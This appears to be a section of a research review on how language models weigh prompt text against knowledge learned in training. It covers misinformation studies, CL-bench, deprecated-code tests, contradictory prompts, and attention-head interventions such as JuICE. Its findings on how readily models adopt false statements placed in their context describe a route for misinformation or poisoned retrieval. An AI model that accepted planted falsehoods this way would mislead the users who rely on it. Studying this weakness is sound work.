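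For nearly every kind of fact, contexts that mentioned the entity being asked about were more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding the word "Definitely" made a statement more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues note that this could be a superficial association between "definitely" and "yes".

### Limits of the one-sentence test

Jeripity Venkata's study presented every false answer in one bare sentence, so it did not vary the quality of the evidence. The account treats quality as the main factor when a document appears alone, but that part rests on comparing earlier studies. Most of the study's questions concern films, books and other creative works, and the leading developers have released newer models since.

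Some of the false answers were implausible. One sentence gave Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another gave John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began decades after his death. A model can reject such claims without firmly remembering the right answer. When the false sentence appeared alone, Llama kept its own answer on 60 questions, some of which had implausible sentences. After Jeripity Venkata removed all 60, the popularity effect shrank but remained significant.

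A program scored the replies by searching for the names, ignoring words of fewer than six letters. It could therefore miss short surnames. String matching also works poorly on replies that mention both people to point out the disagreement.

The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the bare questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence did not contradict anything they had learned well. This might have inflated the adoption rates, but it seems to have done so mainly for Llama. In the reminder condition, Llama adopted the false answer 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when it had been right. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.3% and 98.2% of the time, respectively.

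### What the task requires

An instruction was enough to determine whether GPT-5.5 followed the document or its training in nearly all of its answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, found instructions much less reliable when the document was a full passage. They first identified facts on which a model gave the same answer under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then showed it a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

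The researchers used the same passages for tasks that call for different knowledge. In one task, the model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer, and contradictions made little difference. In another, it had to answer from the passage alone, usually by paraphrasing or drawing an inference. All six models did worse on this task when the passage contradicted their training. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its training.

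A further task required the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly. Under a similar instruction, GPT-5.5 followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences only 6.1% of the time.

The difference in results is more likely due to the passages than to the models. Jeripity Venkata's false answers were random names, and the prompt warned that they might be wrong. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage often gave a defensible view. Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers could protect models against misinformation by telling them to check claims against their own knowledge. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that this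 would work poorly against the most convincing misinformation.

Sun and colleagues also extended the plausible passages with explanations of why the model's original answer was wrong. This helped when the model had to rely on the passage but did harm when it had to rely on its own knowledge. To check whether the extra length was responsible, they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition helped at least as much as an explanation in the tasks that relied on the passage, and distracted the model less in the others. When the model had to report both answers, however, its remaining errors tended to favour the answer from the repeated passage.

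Conflicts also affect models that grade other models' answers. A grader has to compare an answer with a reference answer, whether or not it agrees with either. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human annotators' grades on 50 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.90 between the annotators themselves.

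In one example, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "yes". The graded answer agreed, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because it repeated the dangerous advice. Fifty examples are too few to measure the bias precisely. Sun and colleagues suspect that it is worse in newer models, but they did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader.

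### Several documents at once

A search system usually supplies more than one passage. Chen and colleagues tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system based on T5 that processes up to 100 passages separately, then generates an answer from all of them. They replaced the correct answer in every passage and measured the memorization ratio on two sets of questions.

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
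|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

*Three Regimes* takes the low ratios as a sign that a large volume of evidence overwhelms the trained answer. The third row suggests another explanation, because a system trained with 100 passages rarely fell back on memory even when tested with only one. For Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time and a set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time, so the system had learned from the larger sets to rely on its passages. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding on retriever quality. More text can even have the opposite effect, since *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models built for long prompts relied more on parametric knowledge in a conflict as the context grew.

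Models are more likely to give the trained answer when the passages disagree. On Natural Questions, an average of about 17 of the 100 passages contained the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced it in a random half of these, the system gave the old answer in 52% of cases and the new one in 25%. Even when they replaced it in every passage except the one the system relied on most, the system gave the old answer in 41% of cases and the new one in 33%. These results exaggerate the effect because the replacements were random names, and the preference for the old answer was weaker with more realistic replacements.

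The system's output also depended little on what the passages stated about the answer. The researchers negated every sentence containing the answer in all 100 passages, for example by changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win. The system still gave that answer 71% of the time. It seems to have picked out a suitable name or date whether or not the sentence supported it.

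Xie and colleagues found a similar preference in chat models. The table shows the memorization ratio for different mixtures of passages.

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But GPT-4 had written the supporting passage, while ChatGPT had written the contradicting passages, so GPT-4 may have kept its answer partly because the supporting passage was in its own wording.

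For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than their content. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's rate changed by less than two percentage points.

### When irrelevant text suppresses a correct answer

A model can also rely too heavily on its prompt, which can make prompt edits less specific. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested each of six models on factual questions it had already answered correctly. They added one to four irrelevant documents to the prompt and offered "unknown" as a possible answer. The table shows how often the models chose "unknown" on a set of factual questions.

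| Model | Told to combine the text with its own knowledge | Told that the text is insufficient | Told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

Most models chose "unknown" for about half of the facts they knew, despite instructions to use their own knowledge. Nearly all of these responses disappeared when the model had to write down what it knew first, so the knowledge was still available. The exception was o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering and may already have been doing something similar without being told.

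*Three Regimes* cites Cheng and colleagues for the claim that context of any kind suppresses the trained answer in over 60% of cases, and gives the example of a passage on medieval poetry before a question about a film. But Cheng and colleagues report that figure only for scientific knowledge, and their irrelevant documents dealt with the same kind of fact as the question. For example, they paired a question about one person's occupation with text about other people's occupations. Such text is easier to mistake for a source of the answer than a passage on poetry, and closer to what a prompt edit adds.

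Xie and colleagues found that models failed in two ways when given only irrelevant passages. With one such passage, ChatGPT gave its original answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, though this is reasonable for a model that has to answer from the evidence. Llama2-7B chose an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time.

Even useful text can have this effect. In another test by Cheng and colleagues, the prompt supplied one of the two facts needed to answer each question, and the model had already learned the other. The questions were about invented species based on real ones. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 36% of the time without the text and 60% of the time with it. The researchers also examined 200 questions that Llama 3.1-70B answered correctly without the text but incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and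 wrote that it lacked the necessary information.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that teaches models to follow instructions. This training mostly rewards answering either from a supplied text or from memory, so models get little practice combining the two. The researchers did not test this explanation.

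## Can models apply long or unfamiliar material given in the prompt?

In most of the tests described so far, the model could copy its answer from the prompt. If a sentence places London Bridge in Arizona, the model only has to repeat "Arizona". But when a prompt contains manuals, rules or measurements, the model has to work out an answer that the text does not state. If the prompt sets out the tax law of an invented country, for example, the model must find every provision that covers a particular taxpayer and apply them together.

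Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can apply long or unfamiliar material given in the prompt. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, all written by experts. The prompts average about 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. About half of the tasks depend on the solution to an earlier task on the same context.

| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Example of the material | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
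|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 190 | 663 | The legal system of a fictional country | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | 140 | 566 | The syntax of a new programming language | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | 100 | 471 | A product manual | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 70 | 199 | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1% |

To keep models from answering from memory, the experts invented material, altered real material, or chose very recent or obscure topics. Some of the altered material contradicts what models learned in training, so those tasks also involve a context-memory conflict. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them, so nearly all of its successes depended on the contexts.

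### How one missed requirement fails a task

The experts also wrote 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no questions about an answer, such as whether it gives a film's budget as stated in a particular source. A task has 16.6 rubrics on average, and a model solves it only if its answer satisfies all of them. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average across the ten was 17.2%. There is no human baseline, so we don't know how well people would do.

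GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. It agreed with two other models on more than 90% of judgments, and human annotators found its grading accurate for more than 90% of a sample of 100 answers. The remaining errors could still matter under such a strict rule. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied rubrics, a perfect answer to a task with 17 rubrics would fail about 29% of the time.

Most answers were partly right. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 with less reasoning effort, and it satisfied 76.0% of the rubrics but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. A similar gap can occur when someone puts many edits in one prompt and needs an answer that respects all of them. If a model applies each of 17 edits 95% of the time, independently of the others, it applies all 17 in only about 42% of its answers.

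Zhong and colleagues found 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed because it missed a single rubric. In 75.3% of these, it had broken a local rule, such as a required format or a procedure for unusual cases. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token context defines how to log events. If an event number is missing, the log must contain the exact text "Sequence_Gap_Warning", so a model that notices the gap but leaves out the warning fails.

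They conclude that picking up such rules is a key bottleneck. However, averaging their figures for each type of rule gives a pass rate of about 77%, almost the same as for all rubrics. Rules account for many of the failures partly because they make up more than half of the rubrics.

The more useful finding for prompt editing is that a reader could infer only 23.3% of the rules from the user's question, although 95.5% were traceable to the context. Similarly, a question may depend on a fact edited in the prompt without mentioning that fact's subject.

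To make the rules harder to miss, Zhong and colleagues had the model work in four steps:

1. List the requirements that the context imposes on the task.
2. Write an answer using the list.
3. Check the answer against each requirement.
4. Repair any violations.

GPT-5.1 then solved 28.1% of the tasks. It did worse with lists taken from other tasks than with no list, so the content of the list mattered, not just the extra work. None of twelve existing methods, including several that search the context for relevant passages, improved the score by a full point. The lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the rubrics, yet the model still failed most tasks, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. A user with many edits in a prompt could ask the model to list those that apply before it answers, though the researchers did not test this on factual edits.

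### Ignoring the context and misapplying it

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers. One answer can contain several kinds of error, so the percentages overlap.

| Model | Ignored the context | Misapplied the context | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |
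| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |

Misapplying the context was a more common error than ignoring it for seven of the ten models, although the paper's introduction attributes more of the errors to ignoring it. The better models ignored the context less often, but misapplication stayed between 60% and 66% for every model. Getting a model to ignore the context less often would therefore still leave many errors.

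One of Gemini 3 Pro's answers shows both problems. The prompt contained the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused because the manual listed no such function. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination, which the user had given.

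Someone who adds a long edit to a prompt, such as a revised refund policy, should therefore check that the model can apply the new rule as well as repeat it. The tests should cover particular purchases, including some that fall under an exception.

Scores were still low later in 2026. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same institutions, tested ten models in April on 405 tasks involving everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. GPT-5.4 did best, at 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. These figures aren't comparable with those from CL-bench, because the tasks are different. *From Context to Skills* (2026), also from April, tested models on CL-bench, where GPT-5.1 was still the best of those tested, at 21.1%. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

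In the group chats, models often mixed up the participants or misunderstood whom a message referred to. An edit about a person is probably safer if it repeats the full name instead of using "she" or a nickname.

### Writing code after a function has changed

Programming is a practical way to test whether a model applies a new fact without being asked about it. Software libraries often remove or rename functions after a model's training ends. A developer can state the change in the prompt, but the model then has to use it while writing a program.

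In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama 3 models from Meta on short Python problems. They had each model solve a problem and noted which functions and operators it used. They then gave the model the same problem again, with a prompt stating that Python had removed one of these, or had replaced a function with an identical one under a new name. The table shows how often the new program still used the old function or operator. For replacements, it excludes programs that used both the old and new functions.

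| Model | Function removed | Function replaced | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 94.9% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 84.4% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82.6% | 52.2% | 89.4% |

The models mostly wrote the code they had learned to write. Larger models followed the prompt more often on this task, but less often on the same study's questions about capital cities. One possible reason is that avoiding a function requires a different solution, which a small model may be unable to write. The models are small by current standards, and some of the notices were hard to believe, since Python is very unlikely to remove a basic operator. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how often a modern coding model would make this mistake.

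Bae and colleagues also ran the programs, with any call to a removed function set to produce an error. They suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, because programs that used the replacement were less likely to work. But a program can also comply with the notice by using neither function. When those programs are included, the share of programs that worked and avoided the old function rose from 14.1% to 19.2% for the largest model when the prompt named a replacement, but fell from 11.1% to 9.0% for the middle one. These results are too inconsistent to support a general rule. In another 13.8% of cases, the largest model used both functions, and none of those programs passed.

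#### Detecting and steering the response

The researchers then tested whether they could detect a conflict from the models' hidden representations. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task reached about 98% to 99% accuracy on questions, depending on the model, and 100% on code. However, only half of the code examples contained a conflict, so a probe could have done well by recognizing the wording of the notice.

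In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on factual questions and used it on code. In the largest model, accuracy reached 80.65% at one layer but was close to chance (50%) at most others. They found the best layer by testing all of them on code, so the result does not show that a developer could choose it in advance.

They also tried to change the models' responses by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden representations while the model runs. The vector was

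s = ((u − v) · θ) θ / ‖θ‖

where u is the average representation for prompts with a conflict, v is the average for prompts without one, and θ contains the probe's weights. Adding s was meant to favour parametric knowledge, and subtracting it to favour the prompt. They counted a success only when steering changed an answer that had not already used the intended source.

Steering the largest model towards the prompt, as knowledge editing requires, succeeded in 5.7% and 10.5% of cases on the two sets of code problems. In the abstract, 12.6% is an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is the success rate itself, averaged over both directions, for steering code with a probe trained on questions. It is much simpler for a developer to search the finished program for the old function's name and ask the model to rewrite the program if the name appears.

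### When the prompt contradicts itself

A prompt with many edits may also contain statements that disagree with each other, for example if someone adds an update without deleting the previous version. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 examples of such conflicts. Half of the six types have a correct answer:

- **Temporal:** the statements are true at different times.
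- **Misinformation:** some of the statements are false.
- **Inferential:** the statements lead to incompatible conclusions when combined.

The table shows how often seven models gave the correct answer.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
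| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

The temporal conflicts most resemble a series of edits. In one example, one text places the researcher Alvaro Mata at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated December 2038, describes his 14 years at Macquarie University. The question is which university he attended in 2030, and the answer is Macquarie. Even GPT-5 got nearly a third of these questions wrong, so adding dates to successive edits is less reliable than deleting the old edits.

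The misinformation scores are harder to apply to prompt editing, where the model is meant to rely on the prompt rather than on what it learned in training. One question is about whether activating a certain enzyme reduces lung scarring in mice, and its prompt contains one true finding and two invented ones. The wording may not reveal which finding is true, so the model may have to rely on its training.

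### A bias towards earlier evidence

The other three types of conflict call for a balanced summary, for instance of several opinions about longer school days or of the careers of two people named Peter Cusack. To measure how much each text contributed to a summary, Yang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. With two texts, the credit for text 1 is

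φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Here v is the average log-probability per token that a separate language model assigns to the finished summary when its prompt contains the texts in parentheses. The formula averages the benefit of adding text 1 to an empty prompt and to a prompt that already contains text 2. The resulting balance scores agreed moderately with human ratings (a kappa of about 0.5), but the two human raters also agreed only moderately with each other.

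When Llama 3.1-8B summarised texts about different people with the same name, the first text received 69.0% of the credit. These examples had about three texts on average, so an equal share would be roughly a third. For texts with differing opinions, which averaged four or five per example, the first received 35.0%. All seven models favoured the first text to some extent. When the texts were shuffled, the first position still received 59.0% for same-name texts and 47.4% for differing opinions, so the bias did not simply come from the best text being placed first.

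Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by steering. They ran the model on each text separately and averaged the representations to get a neutral centre, μ. They also ran it on all the texts together, which gave a representation, c, that was closer to the first text's. The steering vector points from the average c to the average μ, and they added it at every step as the model wrote its answer. The method needs a set of example prompts and access to the model's internal representations, but no further training or correct answers.

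| Model and method | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, unchanged | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| Steered towards the neutral centre | 38.7% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Steered to use the context more | 34.7% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unchanged | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Steered towards the neutral centre | 64.1% | 56.0% | 45.7% |
| Steered to use the context more | 65.5% | 52.6% | 42.1% |

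Yang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the bias caused many of the errors. But for Llama, generally pushing the model to use the context, without correcting for position, produced most of the improvement. Position therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. People who can use a model only through a company's interface also can't apply the method.

### Length and position

Models solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the context grew. Dou and colleagues report that most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but 5–10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best, solving 16.2% of the tasks with the longest contexts. Additional reasoning helped more with long contexts than with short ones.

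Length may not be the only cause of the decline, because the harder tasks also tended to have longer contexts. Prompts for empirical discovery, the hardest category, averaged 16,700 tokens, about twice the average for domain knowledge. In *CL-bench Life*, where some contexts exceeded 170,000 tokens, length did not correlate strongly with success. A short edit can therefore still fail if it is difficult to apply.

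Long-prompt tests measure more directly how well models find things in long prompts. In April 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed GPT-5.5's scores on two of them. The model scored 74.0 out of 100 on a version of MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. It scored 58.5 on Graphwalks for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens. These prompts list the connections in a large network, and the model must name every point that leads to a given one. Both tests resemble tasks that a long list of edits creates, which are picking out one of several similar entries and finding all the entries about the same thing. However, neither test involves a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

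*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the best-known study of position, found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt. The test had one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones, and the models tested are now several generations old.

When texts in a prompt conflict, their order can matter even if there are only two, but the direction of the effect varies. In Yang and colleagues' study, summaries favoured the first text. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B was much more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting it came last. No position reliably gives an edit priority, so anyone who depends on a long list of edits should test it in more than one order.

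## Why does training knowledge sometimes win over the prompt?

A language model gives the answer stored during training instead of the one in the prompt when its network adds more to the stored answer's score. How much the network adds to each answer's score depends on training.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traced conflicts between training knowledge and the prompt through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence, so the stored answer ("Paris") always conflicted with the prompted one ("Rome").

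Each layer adds to a representation, so a word's final score is roughly the sum of the contributions of every attention head and feed-forward layer. Suppose the parts that copy from the prompt add 4 to the score of "Rome", and the parts that supply the stored fact add 3 to "Paris". If nothing else favours either word, the difference of 1 makes "Rome" about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris" (e¹). A fairly small change in one contribution can reverse the answer. If copying adds only 2, "Paris" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome".

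### How the two answers reach the last token

The model predicts its answer from the representation of the prompt's last token. Jin and colleagues describe three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers add stored information to the words of the prompt, so the representation of "France" comes to include facts about France.
2. Attention brings the question to the last token, starting with the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France").
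3. In the middle and late layers, some attention heads copy "Rome" from the false sentence, while others extract "Paris" from the representation of "France".

The stored fact thus enters through feed-forward layers but reaches the answer through attention, just as the prompted fact does.

The evidence comes from experiments that change part of a network and measure the effect on the answer. When Jin and colleagues set the output of early feed-forward layers to zero, the probability of the model's answer changed considerably. Doing the same to late feed-forward layers had little or no effect. They also stopped the last token from attending to particular words. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. So the false sentence supported both answers. A prompt edit has to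 name its subject, which gives the model another place to retrieve the old fact from.

When the prompt stated both the stored capital and a different one, GPT-2 XL chose the stored one 97.6% of the time. It then copied "Paris" from the prompt instead of extracting it from the representation of "France". This may partly explain why the systems studied by Chen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues so often kept an old answer when even one passage supported it.

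### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 XL that supply the answer learned in training and those that supply the answer given in the prompt. They calculated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each of its 1,200 heads, then named the top 5% for the learned answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the prompt's answer "context heads".

This calculation can confuse one head's effect with another's, so they then tested the heads individually by path patching:

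1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from step 1 except the one being tested, which gets its output from step 2.

A head is a context head if replacing it reduces the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". The researchers identified memory heads with a similar procedure. They then switched off a small share of the heads of one type, a method they call PH3.

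| Model | Prompted answer, unchanged | Prompted answer, memory heads off | Stored answer, unchanged | Stored answer, context heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8% | 68.9% | 59.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-J | 62.5% | 99.3% | 37.5% | 93.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 53.7% | 97.4% | 46.3% | 98.1% |
| Average of eight models | 50.3% | 88.8% | 49.7% | 93.7% |

These large effects show that the heads help cause the answer. But Jin and colleagues did not test whether switching off the heads damages the model's other abilities.

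Researchers selected memory heads in GPT-J using only questions about capitals. Switching off these heads raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.5% to 90.6% for official languages, but only from 56.8% to 64.9% for continents. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) suggests that such partial transfer happens because the heads found by studying one relation include a group that also affects other relations.

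Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, repeated this kind of test on small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Suppressing five context heads lowered the context-following rate of the pre-trained models by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads hardly changed it. Suppressing five memory heads raised the rate by 4 to 25 points. The models already followed the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases, which left much less room for an increase than for a decrease, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that context heads matter more.

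### Heads that support both answers

The division into two types of head is less clear in some models. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied the same competition between recalling a fact and copying a false one. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and again found specialized heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, but far less specialization in Llama 3.1 8B.

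Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that even an influential head can favor training knowledge with one prompt and the prompted answer with another. They presented each false fact to Gemma-2b in two ways, as a single sentence and as a coherent passage with invented evidence. They then ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the prompted answer in the one-sentence test, and the top four were memory heads by this measure. But when the prompt contained a passage, switching off two of the four made the prompted answer less likely. Switching off one head raised the probability of the prompted answer by 13 percentage points with a sentence and lowered it by 17 with a passage.

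The researchers call this superposition, meaning that one head contributes to both sources of knowledge. The head's effect depends on the representations it receives from earlier layers, which differ between a sentence and a passage.

This also makes it risky to change several heads at once. With a false passage in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 3%. Switching off the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%, even though each of those heads had raised the probability when switched off alone. Changing an early head probably altered the input to later heads, which changed their effect.

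A simplified model with two layers and one head in each shows how training could produce this overlap. The model learns to repeat a word that followed a trigger earlier in the text, and to recall a stored answer about a subject. Its second head can learn both tasks. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the stored answer if

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

C₁ measures how strongly the head attends to the text to be copied, and C₂ measures how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ measures how strongly the head then promotes the copied answer, and C₄ measures how strongly it promotes the stored one. The exponentials come from the formula that turns attention scores into weights. If C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 1, the stored answer wins only if C₄ is more than 2.7 times C₃. Li, Chen and Tong proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head.

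### How JuICE controls the source

Li, Chen and Tong designed a method that allows for heads changing roles. They call it JuICE, for "Just Run Twice". A user first decides whether the model should favour the prompt or its stored knowledge. The method then works as follows:

1. Strengthen or weaken each head separately on four example prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer.
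2. Discard any head that makes the desired answer less likely in any type of conflict. Keep the few best heads to strengthen and the few best to weaken, typically about five.
3. Run the model on the new prompt without any changes and save the outputs of the selected heads.
4. Run the same prompt again, adding a scaled copy of each saved output:

new output = current output + β × saved output

The factor β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. The researchers chose its size using a separate set of examples. The first run records each head's output before anything is changed. With only one run, the correction to a later head would be based on an output already altered by the changes to earlier heads.

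The next table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the true, stored answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

When the prompt contained a false passage, the unchanged model almost never gave the true answer. With JuICE, it did so nearly as often as when there was no conflict. The stored fact was therefore still available, but the passage had kept it from affecting the answer. PH3 did worse than in Jin and colleagues' experiments, partly because its attention heads were chosen using questions about capitals and transferred poorly to other facts, such as the location of company headquarters.

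Prompt editing requires making the model rely more on the prompt. On five sets of questions and sentence-completion tasks, JuICE raised the average accuracy of three models from between 35% and 45% to about 66%. Much of the gain came from a task that asks for an unexpected ending to a proverb, where accuracy rose from about a quarter to three-quarters. On the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues, the best model improved from 38.7% to 58.4% and the worst from 18.5% to 35.3%. Making a model follow a passage that conflicts with its training is still difficult, even with access to its internals.

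*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applied JuICE to cases where a model had stored conflicting versions of a fact from its training texts. The study tentatively concludes that several circuits retrieve different pieces of knowledge and the one that the prompt activates most strongly determines the answer, with no single mechanism for settling conflicts.

### Losing information from the prompt

These experiments mostly concern answers of a word or two. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer answers by Llama2-7B-chat, including summaries. They looked at answers that contained unsupported or contradictory statements even though the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. They developed two scores:

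- **External context score:** for each word the model writes, find the 10% of context tokens to which a head attends most. Average their final-layer representations and measure how similar the result is to the representation of the word being written.
- **Parametric knowledge score:** convert the representation before and after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next word, and measure how much the layer changes them.

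The external context score was lower in answers with errors than in truthful ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The difference tended to be larger for copying heads, whose weights suit them to passing a word on unchanged (correlation 0.41). In late layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in answers with errors. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that copying heads sometimes miss the relevant text, but more often the model attends to it and then loses the information while writing. Feed-forward layers also add too much stored knowledge.

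So far this evidence is only correlational, and neither score measures exactly what its name suggests. The external context score compares the answer with the text, so an answer that departs from the text will probably score low whatever the cause. A feed-forward layer can change the next word to fit grammar or style, and that would also raise the parametric knowledge score.

The researchers therefore also experimented with truthful answers, adding noise to the attention of copying heads and amplifying the feed-forward layers they suspected. Either change made the truthful answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same change to other heads or layers. This shows that these parts affect whether the model answers truthfully, but not that they caused the original errors. Strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers gives somewhat better evidence that they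 did, since the resulting answers were somewhat more truthful, as judged by GPT-4o.

The two scores were only moderately useful for detecting errors. On the main test for Llama2-7B, the best version had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the best existing method. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a faulty answer a higher risk score than a truthful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

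The role of late feed-forward layers remains uncertain. Switching them off hardly affected GPT-2 XL's answers about capitals, but amplifying them affected Llama2-7B-chat's longer answers. The models, tasks and interventions all differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

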